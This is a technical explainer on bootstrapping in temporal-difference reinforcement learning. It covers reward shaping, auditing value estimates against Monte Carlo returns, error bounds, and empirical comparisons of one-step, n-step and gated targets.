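The potential Φ can be any function of the state, as long as it is zero when an episode ends. Over a whole episode, the discounted extra rewards add up to −Φ of the starting state, which no action can change. The value of each state S therefore falls by Φ(S), and the ranking of policies stays the same. Adding c to every reward on an endless task is a special case, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) everywhere.

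Extra rewards that are not potential-based can change what the agent should do. Klassen's slides on the work of Ng, Harada and Russell, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles because it was rewarded for riding towards its goal but not penalised for riding away. Ng and colleagues prove that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential-based shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by describing more fully which changes preserve optimal policies.

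If the potential equals the true value function, every shaped value is zero. In the five-state random walk, for example, leaving on the right gives a reward of 1, and the true values from left to right are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6. With these values as the potential, every move right gives a shaped reward of 1/6 and every move left gives −1/6, including the final moves. Future gains and losses average to zero from every state, so the shaped values are all zero. The table gives averages over many walks by one-step learners whose estimates are correct.

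| Measure | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates' share by size | 89% | 0% |
| Estimates' share of variance | 57% | 0% |
| Sensitivity to a shift | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The environment has supplied no new information. Whoever designed the shaping already knew the true values and delivered them as reward. The shift test gives the same result in both versions because it doesn't use the rewards.

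*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proves that shaping has the same effect on learning as adding the potential to the initial estimates. In the random walk, one learner could start with estimates of zero and receive rewards shaped by the true values, while another starts with the true values and receives the original rewards. When both move from the middle state to the one on its right, the first has a current estimate of 0 and a target of 1/6 + 0, which comes entirely from reward. The second has a current estimate of 3/6 and a target of 0 + 4/6, which comes entirely from its own estimate of the next state. Both TD errors are 1/6, so with a learning rate of 0.1 both estimates rise by 0.0167.

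The two learners keep making identical updates as long as they have the same experiences. Wiewiora's main proof covers Q-learning, and he extends the result to other TD methods and to eligibility traces. The learners also choose actions with the same probabilities under any policy that depends only on differences between action values, such as the usual greedy and exploratory policies. Tracing each estimate to its origin doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the same knowledge counts as observed reward in one learner and as an initial guess in the other.

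Comparing updates with Monte Carlo returns gives the same result for both learners, because the comparison uses only errors. But neither this comparison nor the shift test measures how much of a target is reward. Any measure that divides a target between reward and estimates will give a different result after some harmless changes to the reward.

A share of zero doesn't mean learning is finished. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested shaping with the true optimal values on a 25 × 25 grid. The best actions then have a value of zero and the others have negative values. If all estimates start at zero, trying a best action doesn't change its estimate, so it still looks no better than the actions the agent hasn't tried. Learning was faster when the estimates started slightly lower, because the first success then raised the best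 action above the rest.

### What to report together

A useful report starts with the reward function, including any constant or shaping term, and the initial value estimates. Without these, readers can't tell whether a low share reflects information from the environment or knowledge the designer put into the reward. The report should also give γ, the step count or λ, the rollout length and the average sensitivity from the shift test.

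The size share is best reported alongside the sensitivity, with a note on how the share was averaged. A breakdown by the number of steps to the next reward would show whether a few targets near the reward dominate the result. For the variance split, the two variances and the covariance are more informative than percentages.

On tasks that never end, the programmer should also report the size share after subtracting the average reward, r̄. This can be done in the log, without changing the learner, by subtracting r̄ from each reward and r̄/(1 − γ) from each estimate. Small errors in r̄ matter at high discount factors. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 shifts every logged estimate by 1. Naik and colleagues also propose learning r̄ from TD errors, which works better when the data come from a policy other than the one being learned about. Because r̄ then depends partly on the learner's value estimates,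 the programmer should log it separately from the observed reward.

Monte Carlo comparisons at a few checkpoints are worth the extra work if the report includes claims about how bootstrapping affects learning. Withholding reward is useful only for studying learning after reward stops, and the report must specify whether the experimenter skipped updates or replaced rewards with zero.

If storage is limited, the most useful things to record for each target are its reward part, its estimate part, the current estimate and whether the episode ended there. For one-step targets, these four entries are enough to recalculate the size share, the variance split and the sensitivity later. If the record covers complete episodes, researchers can also recover the Monte Carlo errors.

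## Checking bootstrapped values against actual returns

A target can come almost entirely from the learner's own estimates and still be correct. In the ten-state corridor, nine of the ten targets that changed the one-step learner's estimates contained no reward, yet all ten were correct. A high share of estimated value in the targets does harm only when the estimates are wrong, which can be checked directly by comparing them with the returns the agent collects.

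### Running the audit

The programmer freezes the value estimates and the policy, then runs the agent for new episodes. For each visited state, the program logs the estimate and, once the episode ends, the Monte Carlo return from that state. The estimate minus the average return is the value error, apart from sampling noise.

The returns have to measure the same quantity as the estimates, so they need the same discount factor and the same reward function, including any shaping or bonus used in training. The agent also has to follow the policy that the estimates describe. For PPO, this is the policy with its random action sampling left on. For Q-learning, it is the greedy policy, even if the agent explored during training. To check the value of a particular action, the agent takes that action first and then acts greedily. Stored episodes are a poor substitute for fresh ones because they come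 from older policies, and the network may have fitted chance features of them during training.

Ending a return with a value estimate would mean checking the learner partly against its own predictions. On a task that never ends, the programmer can stop adding rewards once the discount makes later ones negligible. A reward's weight falls to 1% after 459 steps at γ = 0.99 and after 4,603 steps at γ = 0.999. If a time limit cuts off an episode that would have continued, the comparison should exclude states with fewer than that many steps left before the cut-off.

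Averaging the error over all states can hide errors that cancel or that affect only a few states. On a task with a single final reward, it is more useful to plot the error against the distance from that reward, because targets near the reward include much of it, while targets far away depend on a long chain of estimates. Errors that grow with distance therefore point to bootstrapping, while errors of similar size everywhere suggest another cause, such as a network too small to represent the values.

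The distance to the reward has to be known when the agent is in the state, like the length of the shortest path to the goal. Counting back from the reward after the episode creates false errors. Suppose an agent reaches the goal in half its episodes, for a reward of 1, and correctly estimates a state's value as 0.5. Only the successful episodes have a reward to count back from, so every return in the plot is 1 and the estimate looks 0.5 too low.

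### How many episodes the audit needs

If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, one episode gives the exact values along its path. Otherwise the returns vary, and a 95% interval for their average extends about two standard errors either way. Estimating a value to within ±m takes about

(1.96 × standard deviation of the returns / m)²

episodes. The table applies this to a task that ends with a reward of either 1 or 0, without discounting.

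| Chance of the reward | Margin | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±0.1 | 96 |
| 50% | ±0.05 | 384 |
| 50% | ±0.01 | 9,604 |
| 1% | ±0.01 | 380 |
| 1% | ±0.001 | 38,000 |

Checking value estimates takes many episodes when rewards are rare. If each episode has a 1% chance of reward, estimating the value to within 10% takes 38,000 episodes, and an audit of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of including no reward.

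Each point on the plot needs this many episodes. Visiting more states per episode helps much less than running more episodes, because states in the same episode share an outcome. An audit with 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each has closer to 100 independent checks than 100,000.

Noise in the returns also inflates squared errors. Suppose each return is 0 or 1, a state's true value is 0.5, and its estimate is 0.6. The estimate then differs from each return by 0.6 or −0.4. The average squared difference is 0.26, of which 0.25 is the variance of the returns and only 0.01 is the squared value error. If a simulator can restart from a saved state, the programmer can remove the variance term by running two independent episodes from the same state and multiplying the two differences together. The noise averages out, so the product averages 0.01.

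### Why a small training loss isn't enough

The training loss a learner already computes, usually the average squared TD error, can be small even when its value estimates are inaccurate, as the five-state random walk shows.

Correct estimates for that walk rise by 1/6 from each state to the next, so every move produces a TD error of 1/6 or −1/6, and the loss (the average squared TD error) is 1/36. An untrained learner, with every estimate at the initial 0.5, has a TD error of zero on every move except the last, where it is 0.5 or −0.5. A walk from the middle takes nine moves on average, so the loss per move is 0.25/9, which is also 1/36. The untrained learner therefore has the same loss as one with correct estimates, even though its estimates for A and E are each off by 1/3.

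Chance moves cause all of the first learner's loss. Yet the loss can mislead even when nothing is left to chance, as Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show with an exact identity. Take a deterministic path under a fixed policy, and define the residual at step t as the estimate minus its one-step target, which is the TD error with its sign reversed:

eₜ = V(Sₜ) − Rₜ₊₁ − γV(Sₜ₊₁)

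The true values satisfy the same relation with no residual:

0 = v(Sₜ) − Rₜ₊₁ − γv(Sₜ₊₁)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the reward. Writing εₜ for the value error V(Sₜ) − v(Sₜ) leaves

εₜ = eₜ + γεₜ₊₁

The next error can be expanded in the same way, and so can the one after it, until the terminal state, whose error is zero:

εₜ = eₜ + γeₜ₊₁ + γ²eₜ₊₂ + …

Without discounting, the value error is the sum of all later residuals, for any estimates at any point in training. If transitions are random, this holds on average over the possible futures. The intermediate estimates cancel, as they did when the driver's TD errors added up to the Monte Carlo error.

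### How residuals add up

The loss depends on the size of the residuals but not their signs, whereas the value error depends on both, because residuals of opposite sign cancel when added. The table shows the value error at the start of a 1,000-step path when every residual has a size of 0.01, which gives a loss of 0.0001 in every case.

| Pattern of residuals | Error at γ = 1 | Error at γ = 0.99 |
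|---|---|---|
| All the same sign | 10 | 1.0 |
| Independent, either sign | about 0.3 | about 0.07 |
| Alternating signs | 0 | 0.005 |

When residuals have the same sign, the error grows in proportion to the number of steps. Xu and colleagues show that it grows with the square root of the number of steps when residuals average zero and are only weakly correlated. Discounting limits both kinds of growth to roughly the discount horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

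An error of 10 matters more when the true values are small. In a maze with a penalty of 1 per step, the true value 1,000 steps from the goal is −1,000, so the error is 1%. If the only reward is 1 at the end, the error is ten times the true value.

Same-sign residuals arise easily. Xu and colleagues describe a critic whose estimates shrink slightly towards zero on a task with only negative rewards. If each estimate in the maze is just 0.1% closer to zero than its target, the errors compound, and the estimate 1,000 steps from the goal settles at about −632 instead of −1,000. Taking the maximum of several noisy action values also biases targets in one direction.

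This happens only if residuals persist. A table of values that has fully converged on a deterministic path has no residuals and no value error, however long the path. Networks with limited capacity, unfinished training and delayed target networks all leave residuals.

The signed average of the residuals is a quick first check. If the task never ends and the data come from the current policy, that average divided by 1 − γ equals the average value error. At γ = 0.99, an average residual of 0.01 means the estimates are too high by 1 on average. The check misses errors that cancel between states, so it doesn't replace the audit.

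### How the bootstrapped weight multiplies error

Some value error is unavoidable when a learner can't represent the true values exactly. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, prove that TD(λ) with linear estimates converges and bound the error it ends up with. Their setting is a single endless run under a fixed policy. The bound compares TD's final error with the error of the best possible linear fit, using root-mean-square errors that count each state by how often the agent visits it. TD's error is at most

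(1 − γλ)/(1 − γ)

times that of the best fit. This factor equals 1/(1 − b), where b is the bootstrapped weight.

The reason lies in how TD learning settles. Call the best fit's error m and TD's final error e. Since b is a contraction factor, TD's average targets lie within be of the true values. TD's final estimates are the best linear fit to those targets, and fitting never moves two sets of values further apart. The final estimates are therefore within be of the best fit to the true values. Adding the two distances gives e ≤ m + be, which rearranges to

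e ≤ m/(1 − b)

Adding the distances is too pessimistic, because the best fit's error is at right angles to every difference between two linear estimates. By Pythagoras' theorem, e² ≤ m² + b²e², which gives a tighter bound:

e ≤ m/√(1 − b²)

| λ at γ = 0.99 | b | Looser factor, 1/(1 − b) | Tighter factor, 1/√(1 − b²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 100 | 7.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.952 | 21 | 3.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.832 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
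| 0.99 | 0.497 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the best linear fit has an error of 0.1, one-step TD ends up with an error of at most 0.71, and TD with λ = 0.95 ends up with at most 0.18. The looser bound gives limits of 10 and 0.6, respectively.

Both bounds describe worst cases. If the features can represent the true values exactly, m is zero and TD(λ) converges to those values for any λ. The bounds leave out sampling noise, which can make a Monte Carlo learner less accurate than a bootstrapped one on limited data. They also don't cover neural networks or data collected under a different policy, where the final error could be larger.

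Random errors in the targets build up more slowly than constant ones. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* analyses a learner that updates all its estimates at once and picks up fresh noise, with an average of zero and variance σ², on each update. Each one-step update multiplies the variance of the old error by at most γ² and adds σ², so the squared error eventually stays below

σ²/(1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.99, the typical value error is at most 7.1 times the typical noise, whereas a constant bias can produce an error 100 times its own size. For a critic that evaluates five actions at a time, the same formula with γ⁵ gives a limit of 3.2 times the noise. The proof assumes that the average update is linear, which is true when a learner evaluates a fixed policy but not when Q-learning takes a maximum.

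### Testing longer horizons

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, which compared one-step with 64-step DQN, used a task whose true values are known exactly, so it could check value estimates without Monte Carlo returns. The task, a combination lock, is a line of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end. The network sees each state as a binary code, and the order of the states and the correct actions are random, so it has to memorise the whole combination.

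The design removed several other possible causes of failure. The learners trained on fixed datasets that covered all states and actions evenly, so exploration played no part. Each learner had a dataset suited to its type of target and trained for 5 million updates without discounting. The researchers measured the TD error over the last million updates and compared the final action values with the true ones.

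As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step learner's success rate fell faster than the 64-step learner's. The one-step learner also had larger value errors, which its TD errors didn't reveal. These value errors increased with distance from the end, as the residual sum predicts. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target-network updates helped little or not at all.

Xu and colleagues repeated the test on a modified version of the lock, training for 1 million updates. Between 512 and 4,096 states, the one-step learner's root-mean-square value error grew by three orders of magnitude. The residuals probably grew as well, since a longer path alone can't easily explain that rise. With residuals of constant size, an eightfold increase in length would multiply the error by about 2.8 if they were independent and by 8 if they all had the same sign. The residuals may have grown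 because 1 million updates were too few for the longest lock.

This leaves some doubt about the cause, because the residual identity applies equally to a lasting bias in each target and to a value that hasn't yet propagated back from the goal. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* acknowledges that a one-step learner might succeed with a much larger network and a very low learning rate. The experiments show that such a learner performs poorly on long horizons at practical training budgets, but they don't rule out success with larger budgets.

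The lock also shows that a larger share of observed reward doesn't guarantee accuracy. Xu and colleagues replaced a small fraction of the actions in the dataset with wrong ones. The one-step learner's error was unaffected, but the 64-step learner failed even at the lowest rate, which left 88% of the 64-step sequences untouched. Wrong actions that the policy under evaluation would never take lowered its targets. One wrong action in the 4,000th state makes a target too low by 4,000. Xu and colleagues' proposed method, which lengthens a target only when the recorded actions look good enough, had smaller errors than both learners at every lock length.

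Errors can also differ in where they occur. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* describes a small grid experiment that added noise to the targets to imitate approximation error. One-step learning produced its largest errors far from the goal. A critic that evaluated several actions as a fixed sequence spread values quickly, but it had lasting errors at intermediate states because an agent committed to a sequence can't react along the way. An audit that reported only the average error would miss this difference.

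To see whether the result from the lock holds on harder problems, *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* also tested four simulated robot tasks with datasets of up to 1 billion steps. Standard methods often stopped improving well short of full success, and using networks with up to 591 million parameters didn't fix this. Changing only one method's targets from one-step to n-step returns substantially improved results on many of the tasks. Success on the hardest task, moving eight cubes, also required splitting the policy into one level that chose intermediate goals and another that carried them out. These tests measured success, not value error, so the evidence that errors build up through bootstrapping comes mainly from the lock.

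### A critic that sees only part of the state

A critic's estimates can also be badly wrong even when they have the right mathematical form. In the controller that Gözel analysed, the agent observes one variable, which a hidden variable keeps disturbing. The cost depends on the squares of the observed deviation and the control effort. The critic fits a quadratic curve to the expected future cost given the observed variable, and the true curve is also quadratic. At the best policy available to the agent, the true curvature is 1.11, but the one-step critic's estimate is 16.7.

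Over one short step, the hidden variable's push almost cancels the control on average, so a deviation hardly seems to fade. The one-step critic's error comes from, in effect, extrapolating this slow fading to every later step. The critic's curvature corresponds to a deviation keeping its present cost for about 90 steps, whereas the true curvature corresponds to about 6.

When this critic is measured against the whole system, the hidden variable's contribution to future cost is an error it cannot avoid. At a discount factor of about 0.9975 per step, one-step TD could multiply that error by up to 400 under the looser bound and up to 14 under the tighter one.

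The usual training statistics would not reveal the problem. Once the critic has converged, its TD errors average zero and are uncorrelated with its features, so the signed average of the residuals also looks normal. Plotting actual returns against the size of the observed deviation would reveal the problem.

The best policy that uses only the current observation has a 10.4% higher cost than the best possible controller. Learning with one-step targets tends toward a policy whose cost is 35% higher than that of the best observation-only policy. Gözel calculated how this 35% gap changes with λ.

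| λ | b | Cost where the average update settles | Excess over the best available policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 0.2964 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.976 | 0.2921 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 0.800 | 0.2229 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.285 | 0.2198 | 0.1% |

The excess stays nearly flat up to λ = 0.95, a common default, and then almost disappears by 0.99. It has fallen by half at about λ = 0.985, where b is still 0.85. At λ = 0.99, value estimates still have 80% of the weight but do little harm, because the observed part of the target covers the period over which the hidden variable distorts the critic's estimates.

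Gözel found that the halfway point comes when the average return spans 1.9 to 3.4 times the hidden variable's correlation time, a measure of how long its effect lasts. A λ that is safe in one system can therefore be harmful in another. At λ = 0.97, the excess is 29.6% in the main example but only 3.9% if the hidden variable fades twice as fast.

Tests with PPO gave similar results. After 10 million steps, the median cost over five runs was 0.3175 at λ = 0.9 and 0.2338 at λ = 0.99. The medians hardly changed, to 0.3165 and 0.2265, when the networks were given the last 32 observations, which is enough to estimate the hidden variable. Gözel had also predicted that keeping the exploration noise constant would prevent the failure at λ = 0.9. All five runs still failed, while four of five runs at λ = 0.99 stayed near the best available policy.

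The exact results apply to the average update in one simple linear system, and the PPO tests cover one family of environments. In some runs, the strength of the response rose towards the predicted level and then collapsed to almost nothing, which the theory doesn't explain.

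## Choosing how much to bootstrap

Errors in the value estimates distort a target more when its bootstrapped weight b is high, yet most of the agents described above use settings with b above 0.8. Bootstrapping makes targets less noisy and lets the agent learn before an episode ends. It also lets the agent combine useful parts of different episodes and learn from data generated by other policies. These benefits vary widely between tasks, so the best amount of bootstrapping does too.

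### Less noise in the targets

Suppose a robot has a 50% chance of completing its task, and its next movement will either raise that chance to 60% or lower it to 40%. A Monte Carlo target for the present state is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, with a variance of 0.25. A one-step target that uses correct estimates is 0.6 or 0.4, with a variance of 0.01. Both targets average 0.5, but the one-step target varies less because it leaves out the uncertainty that remains after the next step. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives this result for any task that ends in success or failure. The argument requires correct estimates for the next step, which no learner has at the start.

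Kearns and Singh (2000) combined noise and estimation error in one bound, which Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, restate. Their learner works in phases. In each phase it collects N new runs of n steps from every state, then replaces every estimate with its average target. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest value error after a phase is at most

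γⁿ × previous error + (1 − γⁿ) × F

where F = √(3 ln(n/δ)/N)/(1 − γ) is a noise level and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The weight on the previous error is γⁿ, the bootstrapped weight b. The new limit is therefore a weighted average of the previous error and F. Observing more steps helps while the previous error is well above F and hurts once it is below.

The table gives the limit after one phase for γ = 0.9, N = 30,000 and δ = 0.1. N has to be this large because the bound is loose.

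| Previous error | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.195 | 0.199 | 0.227 |

Using twenty steps of observed reward before bootstrapping works best when the value estimates are poor and worst when they are good. The best number of steps, n, falls during training because the error in the estimates shrinks while the noise in the rewards doesn't.

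Pan and Schölkopf point out that the bound ignores both the randomness in which state each run reaches and the noise already in the previous estimates. The bound also grows without limit as n increases, although returns with bounded rewards have bounded variance. They prove that, when values are stored in a table, the variance of n-step TD eventually falls to or below that of Monte Carlo estimates for every n.

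They explain the gain by counting runs. If eight runs from one state reach eight different states, and each of those states has an estimate based on eight independent runs, the new estimate draws on 64 runs. If all eight reach the same state, they all use the same estimate, and averaging doesn't reduce its chance error.

Pan and Schölkopf's experiments used a loop of eight states. Each of two equally likely actions moved the agent forward, one for a reward of 0.25 and the other for −0.25, so every true value was zero. With γ = 0.99 and eight runs per state, a Monte Carlo estimate has a typical error of 0.63. TD with 4, 16 or 64 steps ended up with the same error as Monte Carlo, because all runs from a state reached the same later state. They then gave the agent a 25% chance of staying put at each step, which lowered TD's error by spreading the runs over different states. In that version,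 TD learned faster with longer targets, but its final estimates were noisier.

The Monte Carlo learner in this comparison uses only the latest phase's returns. Averaging the returns from all 2,500 phases would make its estimates far less noisy. The proofs also assume that the learner can sample from every state or draw independent transitions. Pan and Schölkopf leave open whether the results hold for an agent following a single path.

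Direct Advantage Estimation, a method that Pan and Schölkopf analyse, offers a way to reduce noise other than bootstrapping. It also learns how much better or worse each action is than the policy's average, and subtracts that amount from the rewards to remove the randomness in the agent's own choice of actions. In the loop, where rewards have no other source of randomness, the method converged almost as fast as updates using exact averages. When the experimenters deleted 20% of rewards at random, it did slightly worse, because actions couldn't explain the missing rewards. The method needs more memory and computation than TD, and its targets contain another learned quantity, so a log of reward and value estimates needs a third column for it.

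### Combining episodes and using other policies' data

A Monte Carlo return values an action by all the rewards that followed it in one episode. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026) describes a 4 × 4 grid in which the agent has recordings of two routes to a goal, neither of them the best. The best route joins a good stretch of one to a good stretch of the other. Three-step targets undervalue a good opening move because the recorded route later runs into a penalty, which the agent could have avoided by switching routes. With one-step targets, the agent can learn to switch, because the value of a square can come from whichever recorded route continues best from there.

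The same property protects a one-step learner from bad actions in its data. In the combination lock, a few wrong actions ruined the 64-step learner and left the one-step learner unharmed. Xu and colleagues turn this into a formula for the squared value error at the start of an undiscounted task of H steps:

error² ≈ (H/n)L + (1 − 1/n)²H²A²

L is the average squared difference between an estimate and its n-step target, and A is the average return lost per recorded action relative to the policy under evaluation. The H/n term covers errors that accumulate from one target to the next and shrinks as n grows. The term with A covers losses from recorded actions inside the targets and increases with n.

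The table applies the formula to a task of 1,000 steps with L = 0.01.

| Steps in the target | Error if A = 0 | Error if A = 0.001 | Error if A = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 9.9 |

Long targets reduce the error by two thirds if each recorded action loses 0.001 on average, but triple it if each loses 0.01. The table uses the same L for every n, although L will vary somewhat in real training, and the formula assumes that the differences average zero and are only weakly correlated. Even so, the formula explains why a target length that works on one dataset can fail on another from the same task.

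### A 2018 comparison in a three-dimensional game

The classic evidence for mixing observed reward with bootstrapping came from small problems, with values stored in tables or estimated by linear functions. In *TD or Not TD*, Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2018) tested whether the finding held for deep networks that learn from images. In their main task, an agent walks through a maze in the game *Doom*, steadily losing health and regaining it by collecting health kits. Each kit earns a reward of 1, and an episode lasts 525 steps, or about a minute.

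"TD or not TD" compares n-step Q-learning and A3C, a method with a separate policy and critic, with a finite-horizon Monte Carlo learner that predicts the reward over fixed periods of up to 32 steps and ignores everything later. The Monte Carlo learner avoids bootstrapping entirely, but does so by changing the objective.

The bootstrapped Q-learners did best with 20-step rollouts on all three tasks tested, and did worse with much shorter or longer ones. Twenty steps was also close to the best choice for A3C. Full-length Monte Carlo returns performed poorly, so the paper's case for Monte Carlo learning applies only to returns over a limited horizon.

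The researchers then delayed the reward for collecting a kit. A delay of two steps, about a fifth of a second, reduced scores by 30–40% for five-step learners but by only 8–12% for 20-step learners and the Monte Carlo learner. With a delay of eight steps, the five-step learners barely survived to the end of an episode, and the others' scores fell by 30–70%. At 32 steps, every method failed. The Monte Carlo learner had the best scores when rewards were delayed.

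To make rewards sparse, they cut the number of kits in the maze from 16 to four and then to two. In a separate test, they ended the episode after the agent collected one or two kits. The table shows average final scores.

| Learner | Four kits in the maze | Episode ends after two kits | Episode ends after one kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, 32-step horizon | 56.3 | 64.0 | 43.3 |
| 20-step Q-learning | 55.3 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
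| 5-step Q-learning | 48.9 | 71.3 | 74.3 |
| 20-step A3C | 42.3 | 58.2 | 64.7 |
| 5-step A3C | 34.1 | 52.3 | 61.1 |

The Monte Carlo learner matched 20-step Q-learning when rewards were sparse but did much worse when the only reward came at the end of the episode. Amiranashvili and colleagues attribute the gap to the Monte Carlo learner's finite horizon, since bootstrapping lets a final reward affect every update in the episode.

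With two kits in the maze, a human player needed 44 steps on average to get from one to the next, which is beyond the Monte Carlo learner's 32-step horizon. The learner still kept up with 20-step Q-learning. Amiranashvili and colleagues suggest that it did so because Monte Carlo targets are better for learning to interpret images, though it might instead have wandered until a kit came within range. They tested their explanation by training networks on a combat task, freezing the layers that process images, and retraining the rest from scratch.

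| Targets used to train the image layers | Score after retraining with 20-step Q-learning | Score after retraining with Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 20-step Q-learning | 18.0 | 19.9 |
| Monte Carlo | 31.8 | 35.2 |

The image layers mattered much more than the retraining method. In simple grid worlds, where the network received coordinates instead of images, five-step learners did better than both 20-step and Monte Carlo learners. A noisier reward based on changes in health hurt the bootstrapped learners, especially the five-step ones, while the Monte Carlo learner stayed within 1% of its earlier score. The variance argument alone would predict the opposite. Each final score averages only three runs, using the best-performing snapshot from each, so small differences between methods mean little.

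Later work supports the finding that one-step and five-step targets can be too short. The 64-step learner did better on the clean combination lock, and Gözel's controller needed λ near 0.99. But 20 steps is not best for every task. Zheng and colleagues compared one-step and five-step versions of the FQL algorithm on 30 robot and puzzle tasks with recorded data. Success rates averaged 49% and 48%, but the effect of longer targets varied widely between tasks. Five-step targets raised success from 11% to 37% in a giant maze and lowered it from 30% to 4% when a robot had to move two cubes. The agents in the 2018 study learned from their own recent experience, which left much less reason to avoid long targets.

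### Changing the amount at each step

Averaging several n-step returns is the simplest alternative to picking one length. Daley and colleagues proved that an average can have lower variance than a single n-step return with the same b. Amiranashvili and colleagues tested a related method. Their 20-step Q-learner used all lengths from 1 to 20 in each batch, because states near the end of a rollout had fewer observed steps left. When they gave every state a 20-step target instead, the score fell from 78.3 to 69.0 in the basic maze and from 32.4 to 23.5 in the combat task. Part of the drop may come from the longer average target rather than the loss of mixed lengths.

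A fixed-weight average can't adjust for a bad action in the data. Xu and colleagues' Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning extends the target through a recorded action only if the critic values that action at least as highly as the best of N candidate actions at the same state. Otherwise, the target stops there and uses the critic's estimate. The method samples the candidates from a separate model trained to imitate the actions in the dataset.

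Suppose the reward is 0 and γ is 1. The critic values the next recorded action at 5, and the target computed from the rest of the recording is 7. If the critic also values the best candidate at 5, the gate opens and the target is 5 + (7 − 5) = 7. If it values the best candidate at 6, the gate closes and the target is 6.

The rule has some theoretical support. A learner that keeps its values in a table can follow recorded actions without changing the values it converges to, as long as each action's weight is at most its probability under the policy being learned divided by its probability in the data. Xu and colleagues show that their gate is a limiting case of such a weight, for a policy that takes the best action found in the data. The gate doesn't require these probabilities, which many modern robot policies can't supply.

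The experiments tested the method on six groups of simulated robot tasks, with 1 million training steps on recorded data followed by 1 million with new experience. All learners used the same number of targets per update, and each result is an average over five runs.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Gated targets, up to 16 steps | 74% |
| Gated targets, each decision a sequence of actions | 81% |
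| Long-horizon Q-Learning (one-step targets with multi-step penalties) | 62% |
| Best ungated TD learner (8 steps) | 49% |
| Q-chunking (eight actions scored as one decision) | 45% |

The clearest evidence for the gate is that a version with the same 16-step windows but no gate, and no other differences, did worst on average among the TD learners. Before the new experience, gated targets led Long-horizon Q-Learning by less, 40% to 34%. On eight longer tasks, gated targets reached 82%, compared with 53% for 100-step and 46% for 200-step targets, but each method was run only once.

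The gate rarely produced long targets. It used one observed step for 77% of targets, two for 17% and three or more for 6%, with a maximum of six. The average was between 1.3 and 1.5 steps, which at γ = 0.99 would give a b of about 0.985 to 0.987, barely below the one-step value of 0.990. The method that did best on these tasks therefore relied almost entirely on its own estimates. Judged by average b, it was nearly the same as one-step learning, but the choice of which targets to extend made a large difference.

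The gate can close even when the recorded action is good. A recorded action that is no different from the N candidates has only a 1/(N + 1) chance of beating them all, or 20% with four candidates and 6% with 16. Average success dropped from 60% with four candidates to 46% with 16, probably because more good actions failed the test. The maximum window length mattered less, with average success of 61%, 65% and 62% for windows of 8, 16 and 32 steps.

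Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the gate depends on the critic's ranking of actions. The value estimates supply most of the target and therefore also determine how much observed reward it contains. A critic that overrates the candidates will close gates, which removes some of the evidence that could correct it.

Zheng and colleagues choose the length with learned models. One model predicts the discounted reward between two states a given number of steps apart. Another generates a later state and the number of steps needed to reach it. The target is the predicted reward up to that state plus the state's discounted value estimate. The reward model trains on both recorded sums of reward and a consistency rule, which requires the reward for a long stretch to equal the combined rewards for its two parts.

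Across 50 tasks with eight runs each, the method averaged 64% on the 30 easier tasks, where the best competitor reached 59%. On the 20 harder tasks, it averaged 12%, compared with 7% for the best competitors, so most of those tasks remained unsolved. In the giant maze, the five-step learner scored 37% and the method scored 20%.

This design makes the distinction between observed and estimated parts hard to apply. The first part of an ordinary five-step target is the rewards the agent received, but here it is a prediction of those rewards, so the whole target is learned estimates. A programmer who logs the predicted part as observed reward would report a much lower share of estimates than one who counts both parts as learned.

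The γ-return, Gated Q(λ) and *VAPO*'s length-adjusted λ, all described earlier, use other signals to set how much to bootstrap. These methods address different problems, so one that handles noise well may do nothing about bad actions in the data.

### Predicting whether a robot will succeed

Wu and colleagues compared bootstrapping with Monte Carlo training on a task with no intermediate rewards. Their model, eVTA₀, uses a robot's camera images to estimate the chance that the robot will complete its task. It learned from 1,600 attempts, 890 successful and 710 failed. With bootstrapping, the target is the outcome at the last step of an attempt, and at every earlier step it is the estimate from a slowly updated copy of the model given one more image. Because there is no discount, the estimates supply the whole target (b = 1) at every step except the last.

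The Monte Carlo version used the final outcome as the target at every step. The table shows averages over four groups of tasks.

| Measure | Bootstrapped | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates rise during expert demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Estimates fall when demonstrations run backwards | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Successful attempts rank above failed ones | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Squared error of the final estimate (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.04 |

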